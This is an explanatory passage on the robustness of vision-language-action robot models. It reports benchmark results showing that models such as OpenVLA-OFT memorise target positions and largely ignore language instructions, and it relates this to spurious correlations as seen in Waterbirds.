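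Newer models don't improve under every condition. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a model that succeeds in 98.2% of unaltered tasks. With a changed starting position, it succeeds in 96.2%, compared with 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT. With a moved camera, its success rate is 60.9%, about the same as OpenVLA-OFT's, and with changed layouts it is 58.4%, 19 points lower than OpenVLA-OFT's.

These comparisons can't show which pretrained features hold up best, because the models differ in their extractors, heads and training data all at once.

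### Distractors, moved objects and ignored instructions

Fei and colleagues split the layout test into two parts, one with distracting objects added and one with the target moved. Five of the models, including π0 and UniVLA, did only slightly worse with distractors but much worse when the target moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models memorise the target's position instead of learning to recognise it. That would also explain why distractors had little effect, since a model that reaches for a fixed place doesn't need to compare the objects. However, a moved target can also be harder to grasp, and failed grasps lower the success rates too.

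Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97.1% to 81.5%, a smaller loss than most of the other changes caused. When Fei and colleagues removed the instructions altogether, the model did about as well as before on tasks that involve picking up different objects, and got much worse only on tasks with many steps. A good score with reworded instructions is therefore weak evidence that a model understands them, because a model that ignores them would also do well.

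Finally, Fei and colleagues kept the scene and left the image undamaged, but asked for a different object, for example by changing "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell almost to zero. When they examined individual attempts, they found that the models still tended to carry out the original task, so the arm picked up the wrong object.

This resembles the landbirds and forests of Waterbirds. If a scene always comes with the same instruction in training, the scene alone is enough to predict the right movement, so training does little to make the model use the words. Better image features wouldn't correct this, but demonstrations that pair the same scene with different instructions might, because the scene alone would no longer identify the target.
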